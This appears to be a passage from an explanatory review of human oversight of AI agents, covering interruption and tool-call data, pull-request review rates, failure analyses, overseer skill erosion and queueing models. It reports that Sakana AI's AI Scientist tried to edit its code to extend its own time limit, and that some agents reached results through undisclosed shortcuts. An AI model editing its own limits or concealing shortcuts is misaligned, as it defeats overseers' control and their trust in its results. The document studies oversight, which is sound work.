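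Those are upper limits, which people would reach only if they interrupted exactly the turns that needed it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They are an unusual group, because the data include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day.

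The number of interventions is a poor measure of supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent needed less correction.

The drawback of automatic approval is that a person has to interrupt the agent before it does harm. This matters most for actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a program or sending an email) by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At one minute per approval, checking only those would take eight minutes per thousand calls, while checking every call would take almost 17 hours. Checking only irreversible actions requires software that can recognise them in advance, but Claude classified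 the actions in this sample afterwards.

In the same sample, people seemed less involved in harder tasks. Claude found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually propose changes as pull requests, which colleagues review and then merge into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this process at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer publicly asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company supplied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no part in the analysis.

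Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase came from AI. After accounting for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.5 times, and they caution that developers chose when to start using the tools.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more active developers. The number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company didn't review them all as before:

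| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to 99, while the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65. People therefore did more careful reviewing in total, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month and silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

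Careful review also slowed. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests that received written comments went from first draft to merge within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The figure for all the company's pull requests fell again in 2026, but only because more of them merged without written comments.

### Does this count against the overload prediction?

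The company doubled its output without an obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests it merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

The queueing models predict a backlog that grows without limit only if work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it and they neither skip cases nor hurry. This company kept its queue manageable by letting many pull requests bypass human review, not by reviewing each one faster. This fits the models, in which reviewers who don't speed up can keep up only if a smaller share of the work reaches them.

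The steady revert rate is better evidence on whether thinner review lets more mistakes through, but it would barely change even if review had a large effect. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious defect, a review with written comments catches half of them, and a silent approval catches none. Then 3.2% of all changes would have gone through with a defect when reviews with comments covered 39% of changes, and 3.6% would at 21% coverage. A difference of 0.4 percentage points is easy to miss, especially if the AI reviewers catch some of the defects. The number of defective changes would still rise about three and a half times, because there are so many more changes.

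He and colleagues also checked how often developers had to repair their own recent work. In the week after merging a pull request labelled as AI-authored, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after merging one without that label. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The remaining difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance. The two tests rule out only a sudden drop in quality, since they would miss a defect that stays hidden for a year or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

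The evidence also comes from one company, which had no spending limit on AI tools and many new projects. It does suggest that skipping some reviews did little harm in the short run, in a business where people can usually reverse a bad change.

### Is AI-written code reviewed less?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often pull requests were reviewed at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. A pull request counted as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it. The review rate stayed around 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use, and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs.

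This gap disappeared when the study weighted its analysis by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The lowest review rates belonged to contributors the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents. Fewer than 30% of their pull requests received a review, or about 40% in projects that were active throughout. But their review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

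He and colleagues likewise found that AI-authored pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than the same developer's other pull requests that month. Both results fit the idea that work gets less review because there is more of it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Results are less consistent in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, called pull requests. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests people had written with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests also merged faster on average than people's, but those of four out of five agents drew more comments. At the company that doubled its output, AI-authored pull requests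 took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

The time a pull request takes to merge is a poor measure of how carefully it was reviewed. A pull request can merge quickly because it is small or because nobody read it, and a slow one may have spent most of its time waiting.

### Mistakes that start early

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, following a written protocol, to find where the failures began. Most of the runs were question-answering tasks. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of them, and Claude placed the original fault within one step of that mistake in 59% of those 88. Nobody has repeated the annotation by hand under the same protocol. In the 88 runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and its visible result appeared another 67%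 of the run later. In a 45-minute run, that would put the mistake at about eight minutes and its visible result half an hour later.

In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An overseer who reads the log could notice the problem earlier than one who waits for the result. But according to the annotations, human review could have helped in only 33% of the failures, compared with 74% for an independent AI judge. Both figures are judgements, since nobody reran the tasks with the reviews in place.

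An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. Noticing problems may still help, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes any runs that a timely correction saved.

Restarting the agent from its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop was wrong, so the agent would have repeated the failure. In those cases, an overseer needs to give the agent a new instruction as well as restart it.

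Keeping runs short is one way to limit early mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems by Melissa Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, a ten-step run has about a 90% chance of having no errors, while a 69-step run has slightly less than a 50% chance.

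Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability. At five minutes per case, the difference is eight hours per thousand cases. The system that needed less review may have been better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful.

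### What people need to see

People who have time to review can still miss defects if they run the wrong checks. Wang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a team of biologists and computer scientists who test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team examines the outputs and logs after the agents run, rather than watching them continuously, and sometimes discovers that an agent reached its result through a shortcut or with misaligned data. This may not be apparent from the result alone, and scientists can't use a result from an invalid method even if it happens to be right.

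Passi and Singh argue that an overseer must know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to intervene in time. A pause button provides only some of that control. They also describe the AI Scientist, a system made by Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An automatic limit can stand in for a slow overseer only if the agent can't change it.

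### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The models mostly treat an overseer's abilities as constant, except for attention, which declines during a long watch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents erodes the abilities needed to oversee them.

One part of the problem is approval fatigue, in which agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fewer requests might quickly restore their attention, but a loss of skill could last much longer. A programmer who no longer writes code gets less practice at recognising bad code, and a beginner may never learn to recognise it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem as an irony of automation, in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and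 colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so poor oversight could be reinforced in later models.

This would make the hit rate, the share of mistakes an overseer catches, change over time. Suppose a reviewer starts by catching 90% of an agent's mistakes and loses 3% of that ability each month. After a year, the reviewer catches 62%. Even if the agent improves over the same year from ten mistakes per thousand actions to five, the number the reviewer misses rises from 1 to 1.9 per thousand. The monthly loss is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the ability fell by only 1% a month, the reviewer would catch 80% after a year and would still miss about one mistake per thousand actions.

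Much of the evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper comes from older automation, chatbots and essay writing. A more relevant study looked at experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that people take shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the same people were more careful a year earlier.

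The silent approvals at the company that doubled its output may reflect approval fatigue, or sensible triage by reviewers who had twice as much to read. The reviewers may also have had nothing to add to what the AI reviewer had written. Experience may even improve oversight. Anthropic suggests that its experienced users interrupt more often partly because they have better instincts for when to step in. Interruption rates can't establish whether experience improves oversight, because they don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

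Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies including deliberate pauses in the software, rotating overseers, and training that keeps their skills in use. These take time away from reviewing. If a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour and receives 10, a case takes 30 minutes on average from arrival to decision in the standard queueing model. If training takes up an eighth of the reviewer's time, capacity falls to 10.5 cases an hour and the average rises to two hours. A company that schedules this training without adding reviewers or sending them fewer cases may create the pressure that leads to careless approvals.

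### Which numbers are still missing?

The field records give good figures for how much work arrives and how much of it people review. For most of the other quantities in the models, they offer only a rough substitute:

| Quantity in the models | Nearest field record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of errors | Success rates after an earlier error | How fast mistakes spread in real projects |
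| Delay | Time from draft to merge | Time from a fault to its discovery |
| Hit and false alarm rates | Reviews, comments and interruptions | Which cases were actually bad |
| Neglect time | Length of a turn | When the work started to go wrong |
| Utilisation | Pull requests per reviewer | Minutes of attention per case |
| Reversibility window | Share of irreversible actions | How long the other actions stay reversible |
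| Change in skill | Interruptions by experience | Repeated tests of the same people |

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This figure doesn't measure their utilisation, because a user may do something else while the agent works.

The growth rate of errors is especially hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain this drop, since they make both the first failure and the next one more likely. In another experiment, placing wrong answers in a model's history lowered its later accuracy, which is better evidence that errors cause further errors. Neither result gives a doubling time for errors, so neither shows how quickly an overseer has to act.

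Companies could already use their own records to estimate one of the missing delays, the time between merging a fault and fixing it. When a programmer fixes a fault, the project's history usually shows when someone merged the faulty line. The estimate would be too low because it leaves out faults that nobody has found yet.
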